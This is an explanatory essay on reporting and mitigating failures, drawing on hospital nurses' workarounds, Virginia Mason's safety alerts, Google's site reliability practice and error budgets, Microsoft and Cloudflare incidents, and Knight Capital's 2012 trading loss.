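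The nurse followed the mitigate-first norm but without a postmortem, like the Georgetown managers who let cars go on with bad seats. Software teams set aside time for a postmortem after an incident, but she went straight to her next patient. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that nurses had nothing left over after meeting each patient's needs, and that hospitals had no mechanism for learning from these failures.

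Another nurse in the study did speak up. A colleague from intensive care had moved a two-year-old to the oncology floor and left the sleeping child on a specialised bed that the intensive care unit needed back. Rather than just return the bed, the oncology nurse called the unit's manager. She said first that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble, then described what had happened so that the manager could talk to the nurse responsible. Her apology suggests that she thought reporting the problem was bad manners.

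These figures mostly concern problems the nurse hadn't caused. Tucker and Edmondson note that problems carry less stigma than errors, yet nurses kept quiet about the problems 93% of the time. The study gives no comparable figure for nurses' own mistakes, which they had more reason to hide.

### Who pays for speaking up

The person who reports a problem bears the burden right away and gets little of the benefit. This explains nurses' quiet workarounds better than laziness does, which Tucker and Edmondson rule out. Nine of the ten nurses they followed for an entire shift stayed afterwards, for an average of 45 minutes without pay, to finish caring for their patients.

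Suppose that reporting the linen shortage takes *c* minutes and that the chance of anyone fixing the cause is *p*. Without a fix, the shortage will recur *N* times in the next year and cost some nurse *m* minutes each time. The nurse who reports it would have faced only *k* of those shortages herself. In minutes, she can expect to gain

*pkm* − *c*,

while the hospital as a whole can expect to gain

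*pNm* − *c*.

In this example, *m* is six minutes, in line with the study, and the other figures are invented. A report takes 10 minutes, the shortage would recur 50 times, the nurse would meet two of those recurrences, and managers act on one report in five. On average, the report saves the hospital a net 50 minutes, but the nurse loses more than seven. If managers acted on every report, she would gain two minutes.

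Those 10 minutes come out of the care of the patient in front of the nurse, and she probably thinks of them that way. She therefore has a good reason to keep quiet and can feel that she has done her duty. Her report would help patients she may never meet.

The nurses' workarounds took time and also kept problems hidden from the people who could fix them. In interviews, 70% of the nurses said they believed their manager expected them to work through daily disruptions on their own, and asking for help was likely to look like incompetence. When nurses did need help, they often protected their reputation by asking someone they were friendly with, even if another person was better placed to correct the problem.

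Graban (2024), in *Psychological Safety*, divides the reasons for silence into fear and futility. In the formula, fear raises *c* and futility lowers *p*. They need different remedies, since staff will still report very little to a manager who never shouts but also never fixes anything. A nurse in Tucker and Edmondson's study recalled that colleagues on her floor had stopped suggesting changes because nobody seemed to listen. The evidence on *p* is thin but discouraging. PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies* describes related 2001 research by Tucker and colleagues, in which nurses communicated 7% of the problems they met and the hospital changed its system in only one instance.

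In early 1995, at a Detroit-area car plant, Shook saw how fear can discourage workers from stopping the line. An automated process was down, and a worker who was making do without it attached the wrong part to a car. He quickly realised his mistake, but the car had already left his station. The plant had no rope for him to pull, and no team leader was nearby. A red button about 30 paces away would have immediately shut down the entire line and brought a supervisor, whose response he probably wouldn't have liked. He did nothing, and Shook wrote fifteen years later that only the two of them knew what had happened.

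This was worse than a silent repair, because the wrong part stayed on the car. If the worker had stopped the line, he would have faced the consequences within a minute, in front of everyone. If he kept quiet, an inspector, a dealer or the buyer would have to deal with the mistake, and probably nobody would trace it back to him. At Toyota, a worker who pulls the cord to admit the same mistake faces much milder consequences.

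### Virginia Mason's alerts

Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, tried to make speaking up safer and more likely to bring results. Its executives visited Toyota in 2002. Cathie Furman, the nurse in charge of quality, watched a worker stop the line and noticed that the people who came running hadn't come to shout. In a survey at her own hospital that year, most employees said they expected to be punished or fired if they reported their own mistakes, and written incident reports typically sat untouched for months. Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade* describes how the hospital began its Patient Safety Alerts that autumn. Some people feared that health care had so many mistakes that letting staff stop the line would halt work permanently.

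Any employee can raise an alert about something that has harmed or might harm a patient. An executive responds, makes sure patients are safe, and can halt a procedure or take a staff member off the job while others investigate. The hospital chose executives over supervisors to show that it was serious, and the executives agreed to drop whatever they were doing when an alert came. They have no set time limit, whereas a Toyota team leader has a few seconds to respond. But the system is far better than the hospital "stop the line" number that Lean Blog mentions, which sometimes went to voicemail.

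At first only significant events counted as alerts, and executives delayed the remedy by arguing over what was significant. From February 2005 every event involving a patient's safety or well-being counted. The hospital now grades alerts by colour. About 1% are red, meaning life-threatening, 8% are orange, and the rest are yellow. A yellow alert might be about an out-of-date tuna sandwich or a faulty lift, so most alerts, like most pulls of Toyota's cord, are calls for help that don't stop anything.

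Staff were slow to use the system. Some told managers that they had reported problems before and nothing had happened. Others expected their co-workers to shun them. Opinion began to shift after a nurse who was about to give chemotherapy noticed that the patient hadn't had two required tests. The doctor told her to start anyway. She called the chief of cancer services, who backed her, and the doctor then phoned the nurse and abused her for reporting him. The hospital took him off the job while it investigated, and senior executives thanked her in person. The institute's two accounts differ over whether the nurse or the chief made the formal alert, but they agree that the doctor faced consequences for the abuse and that the nurse wasn't punished for speaking up.

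The number of alerts grew quickly. Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* reports that the 50,000th alert came in September 2014 and that the average had reached 879 a month by the end of that year. Virginia Mason had about 5,000 employees, so this works out to about one alert per person every six months. The nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study ran into five or six problems in a single shift. Many of those would be too minor for a safety alert, and Virginia Mason may have had fewer of them, but its staff were probably still working around many problems without telling anyone.

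These counts show that people used the system, but they don't show whether patients were safer. Alerts can rise because care has become more dangerous or because staff report problems more openly. The *Seattle Times* found that Virginia Mason had reported more adverse events over three years than the city's other three major hospitals, and a state official said this was because it was generally more conscientious about reporting them. In the hospital's own 2013 survey, 80% of respondents agreed that staff spoke up freely about risks to patients. The share of staff taking the survey had risen from 16% in 2004 to 88%, so comparing these answers with earlier ones would partly compare different groups of people.

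Virginia Mason's main evidence that alerts reduce harm is financial. Its liability insurance expenses fell by 26% from 2007 to 2008 and by another 12% the following year. The institute also reports a 74% fall in liability claims between May 2005 and May 2015, although the same article gives the hospital's goal as lower premiums, which are not the same as claims. Neither expenses nor claims measure injuries. Furman explains that the hospital learns early from alerts that something has gone wrong, so it can apologise and pay the patient's extra costs, which makes people less likely to sue. Claims could therefore fall even if the hospital injured as many patients as before. The institute also credits alerts with helping to reduce injuries from falls, but it gives no figures for that and no comparison with similar hospitals. The institute belongs to the hospital, so it has a reason to present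 the alerts as a success.

The alert system did not prevent the death of Mary McClinton, who came to Virginia Mason in November 2004 for treatment of a brain aneurysm. By the start of that year, according to informal surveys, everyone on the staff knew what an alert was, and about a third had made one. The hospital had recently changed its skin antiseptic from a brown liquid to a clear one. The antiseptic was in a bowl on the preparation table, beside bowls of contrast dye and saline, and all three liquids looked the same. A technician labelled a syringe as dye and filled it with antiseptic, and the radiologist injected it. McClinton woke in terrible pain. The radiologist called an alert immediately, but the antiseptic was already in her blood vessels, and she died 19 days after the procedure.

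Some people had come into the room before that day, seen the bowls, and wondered whether the arrangement was safe, but they said nothing. Speaking up would have meant questioning how a colleague had set up the table, over something that, as far as they knew, had never hurt anyone. In a memo quoted by Smerd (2007), the hospital admitted that many people had known of the hazard and of a simple way to prevent it, and that no one had acted. Afterwards the hospital put the antiseptic on swab sticks so that nobody could draw it into a syringe.

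## Google's rule of restoring service first

The nurse who ran out of linen had to find clean sheets, look after her patients and report the shortage, but she didn't report it. Google gives these jobs to different people. Under its practice of site reliability engineering (SRE), software engineers run a service and build the tools that keep it running. According to Ilmo's *My notes on the SRE book*, Google caps their operations work at 50%, which leaves them time to prevent the next failure.

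### One outage from alarm to postmortem

Google describes an outage in Google Kubernetes Engine, which customers use to create clusters, or groups of machines that run their software. One Thursday, customers in Europe could no longer create new clusters, though existing ones kept working. At 6:41 a.m. Pacific time, an automatic test alerted Zara, the engineer on call in London. She confirmed that the fault was affecting real users and declared an incident at 7:06.

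At Google, the person who declares an incident usually becomes the incident commander, who coordinates the response and holds every other role until someone else takes it. An operations lead works on the system itself, and a communications lead keeps everyone else informed. Google adapted this arrangement from one that firefighters set up in 1968 for wildfires.

The declaration also brought in Rohit, a customer support engineer in Zurich. Zara explained the problem to him while two of her teammates went through the error messages. At 7:24 he posted a notice telling users that cluster creation was failing in western Europe. Nobody found a plausible cause for another two and a half hours.

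Zara was slower to organise the engineers, and several investigated separately. At 8:45 Il-Seong, a senior engineer, arrived at work in Seattle. He compared the time of that day's release with the times of the alarms and concluded that the release wasn't to blame, so undoing it would not have helped. By 9:10 a dozen people had joined but had found neither a cause nor a mitigation. Zara handed command to Il-Seong, who knew the procedure better, and became operations lead. Another Seattle engineer, Herais, took over communications inside Google and emailed for more experts, while Rohit kept dealing with customers.

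One of the experts noticed that a program that signs security certificates wasn't starting. Its image, the packaged copy that servers download, seemed to be corrupt. A developer found that the download failed in Europe but worked in the United States, so at 9:56 the team knew roughly where the fault was. Some engineers began rebuilding the software to fetch the image from elsewhere, but after an hour they found a second place that used the bad source and had to start again. Meanwhile, a colleague discovered that the servers were getting the image from Google's own store, not from the outside supplier that everyone suspected. Google's staff deleted the corrupt copy at 11:59, and by 12:11 the errors had stopped. The postmortem listed 28 follow-up tasks.

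The outage lasted 6 hours and 40 minutes, so it must have begun at about 5:30, more than an hour before the alarm. Google concluded that the team had lacked a generic mitigation. With a tool for returning all images to a known good state, they could have ended the outage by 10 a.m., about two hours sooner, as soon as they knew the fault's general location. But customers would still have waited four and a half hours, and before 9:56 nobody had much reason to try such a tool. Even when restoring service comes first, responders have to diagnose a problem well enough to choose a mitigation.

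### Telling people during the repair

A second case shows how much work communication can take. In mid-2015 lightning struck the power grid near a Google data centre in Belgium four times within two minutes, and many disks lost power. While engineers restarted machines, the communications lead followed their work, asked questions and passed on the answers. Company leaders wanted to know how bad the problem was and whether someone was dealing with it. Other teams wanted to know when they could use their storage again. Customers needed to hear that their disks were affected, and those who had already complained wanted workarounds and an estimate of when the problem would be fixed.

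If all these people had called the engineer who was restarting the machines, the restart would have taken longer. Crume and colleagues give this as the reason for having a separate communications lead, whose updates leave the operations lead free to mitigate the problem. The updates also matter because people who hear nothing assume that nobody is working on it.

The team needs a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the broken service. In February 2017 a fault in Google's login system logged 350 million users out of their devices and services. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues recall in *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering* that the response teams had expected to manage the incident over Google's own chat and video services.

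### The running record

Google recommends that once three or more people are working on an incident, they keep a shared document listing their theories, the causes they have ruled out and any useful logs, which are the system's automatic records of its activity. O'Reilly's *Example Incident State Document* reproduces Google's model document, which describes an invented outage. At 15:21 an engineer called Jennifer writes that she is sending all traffic to one "sacrificial" cluster so that the others can recover. At 15:28 she writes that she is doubling the service's capacity. A colleague who joins at 15:30 can see both changes without interrupting her.

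The record becomes more valuable as people tire. In October 2017 PagerDuty, which sells software for paging engineers, spent more than ten hours on an incident in which its servers' clocks had drifted. It changed the commander and the engineers every four hours. Without good notes, each new group would probably have repeated some of the last group's work.

Someone from Toyota might object that mitigation destroys evidence, and notes also help to answer this objection. Restarting a server clears its memory, which makes the failure harder to explain, just as a broken seat is harder to explain once it has left its station. Deleting a corrupt image removes the best clue to how it became corrupt.

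Google replies that responders can save evidence, such as logs, while they restore service. This is easier with software than with seats, because a copy of a log is as good as the original, and engineers can keep a faulty version and run it again later, away from customers. But Google admits that some failures occur only when a system has reached a particular state, which engineers may be unable to recreate. A quick restart can then destroy the evidence they need to explain the failure, so it may be worth taking one faulty server out of service and leaving it untouched.

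### Fly the aircraft first

Google borrows its order of priorities from pilots' training. Instructors teach novice pilots that their first responsibility in an emergency is to fly the aeroplane, and that troubleshooting comes second to landing everyone safely. A pilot who becomes absorbed in a warning light may lose control of an aircraft that could still have landed.

US law gives pilots the freedom to act on this priority. Section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general operating rules in that part of the code, but only as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must send a written report if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)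 asks for one.

The pilot can write that report after landing but has to tell air traffic controllers sooner. According to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who uses this power to depart from an air traffic control clearance must notify the controllers as soon as possible and obtain a new clearance. If smoke fills the cockpit, for instance, the pilot can descend at once but must tell the controllers quickly so that they can move other aircraft out of the way.

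Google's procedure also calls for an early signal and a later explanation. It is stricter about the explanation, since a team must write a postmortem after a serious outage even if nobody asks for one. The comparison with flying is imperfect because engineers can often stop a service, but a pilot can't stop in mid-air to inspect the engine.

### Seven mitigations and what they need

Responders can restore service quickly only if someone has given them the means. Mace lists seven generic mitigations, all of which take work beforehand.

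To roll back, a team needs a version known to be good and a tested way to return to it. Mace warns that far too many teams learn during an outage that their rollback isn't safe. A failure that Walcer and colleagues describe suggests how a rollback can become unsafe. In March 2022 Google removed a field from a payments database after deleting every use of it from the code. One part of the live system was still running older code that needed the field, so customers couldn't complete their payments. Rolling software back to a version that needs a deleted field would cause the same failure.

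A data rollback restores earlier data without changing the software. It suits services that publish content prepared by an automatic process, if the team keeps earlier copies and can tolerate losing whatever has changed since. A map service could go back to yesterday's map without much harm, but a shop that went back to yesterday's orders would lose today's.

Two of the mitigations are for overload. The first is to degrade the service, which means doing less work for each request. A shop could stop showing recommendations, for example, but keep taking orders. Its engineers have to build this reduced mode in advance. Mace thinks that trying to create one during the outage will always go badly. The second is to upsize, which means adding more copies of the service. This requires spare machines and a good understanding of what else has to grow. If the shop doubles its web servers but not its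 database, the overload may only move to the database.

A block list blocks requests that crash servers and users who send far too many requests. The team needs a way to recognise these requests or users and a filter that rejects the requests before they do any damage. Quarantining a user works only if engineers have built the service so that they can separate one user's work from everyone else's, and it adds nothing if users' work is already separate.

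The last of the seven, draining, moves traffic away from a failing location. It requires another location that can serve the same users and has room for them, so it doesn't work for products that tie each user to one place. Engineers tried a drain during the Google Home outage of 2017, and the errors moved with the traffic to other clusters. Mitigation can destroy evidence, but this attempt gave the engineers more evidence that the limit on requests was to blame and not the original cluster.

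Mace adds that these tools won't work if nobody uses them. An unfamiliar tool is dangerous even when the user is skilled, and a complex system can react to it in ways that no one predicted. Teams therefore need to practise using their mitigations before an incident.

### Matching the risk to the outage

A mitigation can also make an outage worse. Walcer and colleagues describe a 15-minute global YouTube outage in 2016, caused by a bug in its caching system. Responders tried a risky way of shedding load, which means deliberately refusing some traffic. This didn't fix the outage, and it set off a cascading failure, in which the failure of some parts of a system overloads others until they fail too. Walcer and colleagues conclude that the riskiness of a mitigation should scale with the severity of the outage. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital also increased its loss by attempting a repair.

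Some simple arithmetic shows why severity matters. Suppose that an outage affects a share *s* of users. A mitigation ends it immediately with probability *p*, takes the service down for everyone with probability *r*, and otherwise does nothing. If a total failure would last as long as the original outage would have, the mitigation is worth trying when

*ps* > *r*(1 − *s*), or equivalently *s* > *r*/(*p* + *r*).

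If a fix has a 60% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a total outage, the threshold is 25% of users. When 2% of users are getting errors, responders should look for something safer, since the other 98% could lose a working service. When 90% are getting errors, the fix is worth trying because only 10% could still lose service. The threshold rises if the total outage would last longer than the original one, as a cascading failure well might.

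The YouTube outage was already global, so it is an imperfect example of responders taking a large risk over a small problem. It better supports the next lesson Walcer and colleagues draw from it, that an outage is a terrible time to try a risky process for the first time. Practice lowers *r*, or at least lets the team discover before an outage that *r* is too high.

Walcer and colleagues would let software apply a remedy automatically if a clear signal identifies the failure and the remedy is well tested. Some companies now use AI agents as responders.

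### How Microsoft's incidents ended

Engineers at Microsoft have often ended cloud incidents without correcting the code. In *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2019) examined all 112 severe incidents that software bugs caused in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, between March and September 2018. Engineers patched the faulty code in 44% of them. In the other 56% they restored service another way, most often by changing the conditions in which the software ran, for example by restarting a process or moving its work to another machine. Somebody could in principle have patched these bugs too, but the engineers left the patch for later or never made one.

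*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) covers 152 severe incidents, with all kinds of causes, in Microsoft Teams, the company's meeting and messaging service. According to Satarin's (2023) slides on the paper, code bugs caused 27% of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.9% with a code fix. They ended 22.4% with a rollback and 21.1% with a change to the infrastructure, such as adding capacity. They ended another 13.2% by correcting the configuration, the settings that control how software behaves. In total, engineers ended 79% of the incidents without correcting either code or configuration.

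Microsoft's own summary, by Wang, Bansal and colleagues in *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, gives nearly the same figure but applies it only to incidents caused by code or configuration bugs. The shares in the slides add up to that figure for the whole sample, so the restriction in the summary is probably a mistake.

The pattern is similar in newer services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that code bugs caused 21.5% of severe incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, but code fixes ended only 7.6%. Rollbacks ended 15.2%, and 19.7% went away on their own. In another 22.4%, engineers improvised, as when they blocked a malicious user who had got around a limit on request size. The paper does not disclose the number of incidents.

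These figures show what engineers at one company did, but not whether they were right. In the Teams study, rolling back was much faster than fixing code or configuration by hand, but engineers can roll back only when a recent change is to blame, and those incidents may be easier to resolve. The delays are a better argument for preparing mitigations. In about 30% of the Teams incidents, poor documentation, poor procedures or manual steps slowed mitigation even after engineers had identified the cause, so finding the cause sooner wouldn't have removed those delays.

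### When the fault comes back

If engineers end most incidents without changing the code, they may leave many faults in place. Once mitigation stops the errors, engineers can easily overlook the underlying fault, as the Google Home team discovered.

Google's answer is the postmortem, which a team must write when an incident uses too much of its service's error budget, the amount of failure the service is allowed over a period. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes an imaginary game service that aims to answer 99.9% of requests successfully. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, or 200 errors, the team must write a postmortem with at least one task of the highest priority that addresses the root cause.

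Smaller faults can also trigger action if they keep returning. When one type of outage uses more than 20% of the budget over a quarter, the team must put work on it at the top of the next quarter's plan. At the same traffic, a 13-week quarter has a budget of 3,250 errors, so the limit is 650. A fault that causes 70 errors each time stays well below the limit for a single incident, but it passes the quarterly limit the tenth time it occurs, even if responders mitigated it each time without finding the cause.

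Restoring service first works only if teams do the follow-up. Ghosh and colleagues excluded about 35% of incidents because those incidents lacked a complete postmortem. Some of the postmortems may simply have been unfinished, but a third is a large share for a norm that depends on them. The Azure study doesn't show how many faults remained, because the incident reports didn't record engineers' later patches.

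### When releases stop

Teams that restore service first have something like a line stop. Under Thurgood's policy, a team that has exceeded its error budget for the previous four weeks halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority problems, until the service is back within its target. Users can keep playing the game throughout. The team halts changes because Google estimates that they cause roughly 70% of its outages.

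Both Toyota and Google stop the process that introduces new defects, but Google tolerates far more failures first. A Toyota line stops for one bolt that nobody can fix in time, whereas the game service can fail 1,000 requests before anyone has to stop releasing. The budget exists because Google accepts some failure in exchange for frequent changes. Thurgood's policy also says that halting change is undesirable and that a freeze isn't a punishment.

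One version of the rule is closer to Toyota's, in that not knowing the cause is part of the reason to stop. Google Cloud describes a policy under which reliability engineers block releases when the 30-day error budget has run out and nobody has found the root cause.

A release freeze can last a month. A service with a 99.9% target may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. If it uses all of that in one afternoon, releases stay frozen until that afternoon drops out of the 30-day window. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, concede that a company may find this unacceptable, and they suggest at least slowing releases drastically. They regard a full freeze as a last resort. Before that, a team might spend half its time on reliability instead of 5%, or pay for extra capacity if that would help.

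A freeze can also cause problems when it ends, because any new features that developers wrote during it reach users together. Google's engineers expect an unusually bad week after the freezes they impose around Black Friday and New Year. Walcer and colleagues similarly recommend frequent releases because long gaps make it harder to judge whether a change is safe. A freeze therefore helps only if developers use it to make the service more reliable.

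Sometimes a company can't wait for a freeze to end, for instance because it has promised a feature for a conference. Hilton and colleagues propose giving product managers a "silver bullet", a strictly limited right to release something during a freeze. Each use counts as a failure and requires a postmortem, so managers have a reason to use it sparingly.

Engineers also stop individual changes. Walcer and colleagues recommend that anyone making a risky change know beforehand how to halt or reverse it with one simple action, which they call a big red button. Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because the engineer who had submitted a change unplugged their desktop computer before the change could spread.

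### Cloudflare halts its changes

Cloudflare, a company whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, had two large outages within three weeks in late 2025. On 18 November, a faulty configuration file for detecting bots spread across its network in seconds and disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. The company began work on releasing configuration changes gradually, as it already did with software, but had not finished when the second outage came.

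Cloudflare (2025) explains that on 5 December it was protecting customers against a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. The main change was going out gradually, but an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. Nobody needed the tool at that moment, so engineers switched it off with a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a rule that causes problems. The killswitch's instructions reached every server within seconds.

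Engineers had used the killswitch in several earlier incidents and followed its written procedure, but no one had ever applied it to this type of rule. Doing so exposed a years-old bug, and customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic began to have errors. According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), every feature added for reliability also adds complexity, and with it new ways to fail. Practice with a mitigation is only a limited guide to how it will behave in untried cases.

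Cloudflare declared an incident three minutes after the change went out. Engineers reversed it 21 minutes later, and traffic recovered within a minute. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing a repeat, attributes part of the delay in both outages to security controls that kept staff away from the tools they needed. A pilot in an emergency has both the authority to break a rule and the controls within reach. Cloudflare's engineers had emergency access too, but only a few people could use it, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare has since created backup access to 18 important services, and in April 2026 more than 200 people practised using it.

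After the December outage, Cloudflare locked down all changes to its network until it had better ways to mitigate and reverse them. It did this because the next bad change could have spread just as fast, even though it already knew what had caused the outage. Cloudflare reported in 2026 that most of its internal configuration changes now go out in stages, with monitoring and automatic rollback.

A halt after the first outage might have prevented the second, but only if it had been strict. Thurgood's policy exempts security fixes, and the engineers were working on one when they used the killswitch. Switching off the testing tool did nothing to protect customers and could have waited, but engineers in a hurry could easily have counted it as part of the fix.

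## Knight Capital, 2012: a repair that enlarged the loss

Cloudflare's engineers ended the December outage by reversing the change that had triggered it. Engineers at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, tried the same fix on 1 August 2012, but it spread the fault. Knight lost more than $460 million on mistaken trades in the first 45 minutes of trading that day.

The fullest public record is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market's regulator, settled its case against Knight. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the web engineer John Allspaw warns against treating the order as a postmortem. The SEC's job was to identify broken rules, not to explain why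 people acted as they did. For example, the order doesn't give the time of the attempted repair or the signs that led engineers to try it.

### One server out of eight

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. A program called SMARS, which ran on eight servers, sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. If a customer wanted to buy 1,000 shares, SMARS could split the order into smaller ones and send them out as sellers appeared.

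SMARS had an old feature called Power Peg, which used a counter to add up the shares traded so far and stopped sending small orders once the customer had all 1,000. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. If anything had switched Power Peg on after that, it would have kept buying after the customer's order was complete.

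In the summer of 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. Engineers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order, so that SMARS could recognise orders for the programme. The flag had once switched on Power Peg. A server with the new code would treat "yes" as marking an order for the new programme, but a server with the old code would still run Power Peg. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg on every server, which would have made the double meaning harmless.

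Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed the eighth server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring this. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a retelling based partly on insiders' accounts, attributes the omission to a script that couldn't connect to one server and reported success anyway. That is plausible, but the retelling gives the number of servers as ten, while the SEC counted eight, so its details are less reliable than those in the SEC's order.

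### The morning of 1 August

The first warning came at 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. Some flagged orders had arrived for early trading, and one of Knight's systems began to email staff about an error labeled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before 9:30. Power Peg was a feature that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, so the emails might have puzzled anyone who read them. But they weren't designed as alarms, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived. Knight had nobody assigned to answer them as a team leader answers the lamp on Toyota's line.

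When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the exchanges. These produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for a total of 397 million shares. On average, there were about 19,000 trades for each customer order and nearly 1,500 trades a second.

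Senior staff at Knight saw large holdings building up as the market opened. Exchange officials phoned the firm at about 9:35, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), but Knight's staff had trouble locating the problem. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012), in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, compared the exchange's total trading that morning with the average for the previous seven days. Volume was 12% above average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. The gap peaked at 9:58, when volume was about six times normal, and had nearly closed by 10:15.

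Accounts differ on who stopped the orders. The SEC found that Knight stopped sending them, and *The Knight Capital Disaster* says the firm decided to shut down trading at 10:15. The Journal's sources said the exchange called Knight several times before deciding to shut it off. Both could have acted at around the same time.

By then Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. Most of the loss probably came afterwards. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) explains that Knight's own buying had pushed prices up, so it had to sell the shares for less than it had paid. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*. Knight first put its loss at $440 million and later at $461.1 million (Wagner,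 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*).

Knight's $460 million loss averages about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes, or $170,000 a second. The loss did not build up evenly, because trading grew heavier during the morning and the final amount depended on the prices Knight got later. Within a week, a group of investors rescued the firm with $400 million in exchange for most of the company.

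### Why the old version spread the fault

Trading had gone wrong on the first day that Knight used its new software, so it was natural to suspect the software and roll it back. A rollback is the most common generic mitigation. A strategy quoted by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, is to reduce the harm to customers first, even before anyone knows whether the new release caused it. Allspaw likewise thinks nobody should be surprised that Knight's engineers tried a rollback.

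Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers went back to the old code, which included Power Peg. Customers' orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", and the flag now started Power Peg on those seven servers, as it had on the eighth since the market opened.

| Situation | Servers with the old code | Flagged orders arriving? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
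| Before the release | All eight | No | Power Peg stays off. |
| Market opens on 1 August | One | Yes | The eighth server sends orders without end. |
| After the rollback | All eight | Yes | Any of the eight can send orders without end. |
| If the eighth server had also received the new code | None | Yes | SMARS handles the orders correctly. |

The old version had been safe in July because nobody was sending it flagged orders. When the engineers restored it in August, those orders were still arriving. The trouble came from the eighth server, the only one without the new code, so they needed to finish the release or switch that server off instead of restoring the old version.

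According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the most common reason Amazon's engineers can't roll back is a change in how programs communicate, such as a new format that old software can't read. When they do roll back, they change the programs that write messages before the ones that read them. At Knight, that would have meant stopping the flagged orders before changing SMARS. The eighth server might have continued processing the orders it already had, but the other seven would have had no new ones to misread.

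AWS also describes an engineer who, during a change like Knight's, confirmed at each stage that every server had taken the new version. That check would have pointed Knight's staff to the eighth server. Without it, they could still have rolled back one healthy server and watched it. If that server had also begun to send endless orders, they would have had six healthy servers left and a strong clue to the cause.

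The SEC found that the rollback made the problem worse but didn't estimate by how much. *The Knight Capital Disaster* also reports that losses accelerated after the rollback. Trading peaked at 9:58, which is consistent with a rollback shortly before then, but volume had been climbing since the opening, so the peak doesn't show when the rollback happened or how much of the $460 million loss it caused.

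### What a stop would have required

Closing the whole firm for the day would have cost Knight about $4.6 million in revenue, based on the previous quarter's $289 million over 63 trading days. The fault cost about that much every 27 seconds. Customers might also have taken their business elsewhere during a shutdown, but some did that anyway after the accident. Switching was easy for them. TD Ameritrade, a large customer, described Knight as one of many places it sent orders.

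An automatic limit was the surest way to stop in time. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The account ended up holding positions of about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Even at a hundredth of that rate, it would have taken under a minute and a half. Knight could also have compared the orders going into SMARS with those coming out. A few hundred customer orders were producing millions of orders, so even a very crude check would have caught the fault.

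Knight relied on staff to watch its positions on a screen. The monitoring tool showed the positions but not their limits, which staff had to remember. It raised no alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

Without an automatic limit, someone had to have the authority to disconnect SMARS. Traders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that firms normally have a command to halt trading at once. *The Knight Capital Disaster* mentions a kill switch, so Knight may have had one that nobody used for 45 minutes. The SEC found that the firm relied mainly on its technology team to find and fix the problem while trading continued. People asked to find a bug will naturally keep looking for it, and an engineer may well feel that closing a large broker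 is someone else's decision.

That person would also have needed a rule for when to disconnect. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on this and had none. A call on Toyota's line becomes a stop by default, but at Knight trading continued unless someone decided to end it, and the people who might have done so were still hoping to find the cause. If the rule had been to disconnect when nobody had found the cause within five minutes of the exchange's call, Knight would have disconnected SMARS at about 9:40. It would have lost about $100 million at the average rate, and probably less because trading was lighter at the start.

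### What else the regulator found missing

The SEC also faulted Knight for precautions it hadn't taken before that morning. A second person checking the release could have found the missed server, and a test in 2005 could have shown that Power Peg no longer stopped when it should. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for releasing software, but the group responsible for SMARS didn't.

Knight had also had a smaller accident ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then changed that desk's system so that it would stop offering prices after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a list. In effect, it gave an automatic stop to the system that had failed without asking whether its other systems needed one, as a postmortem is supposed to do.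 The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only "the exact problem at hand".

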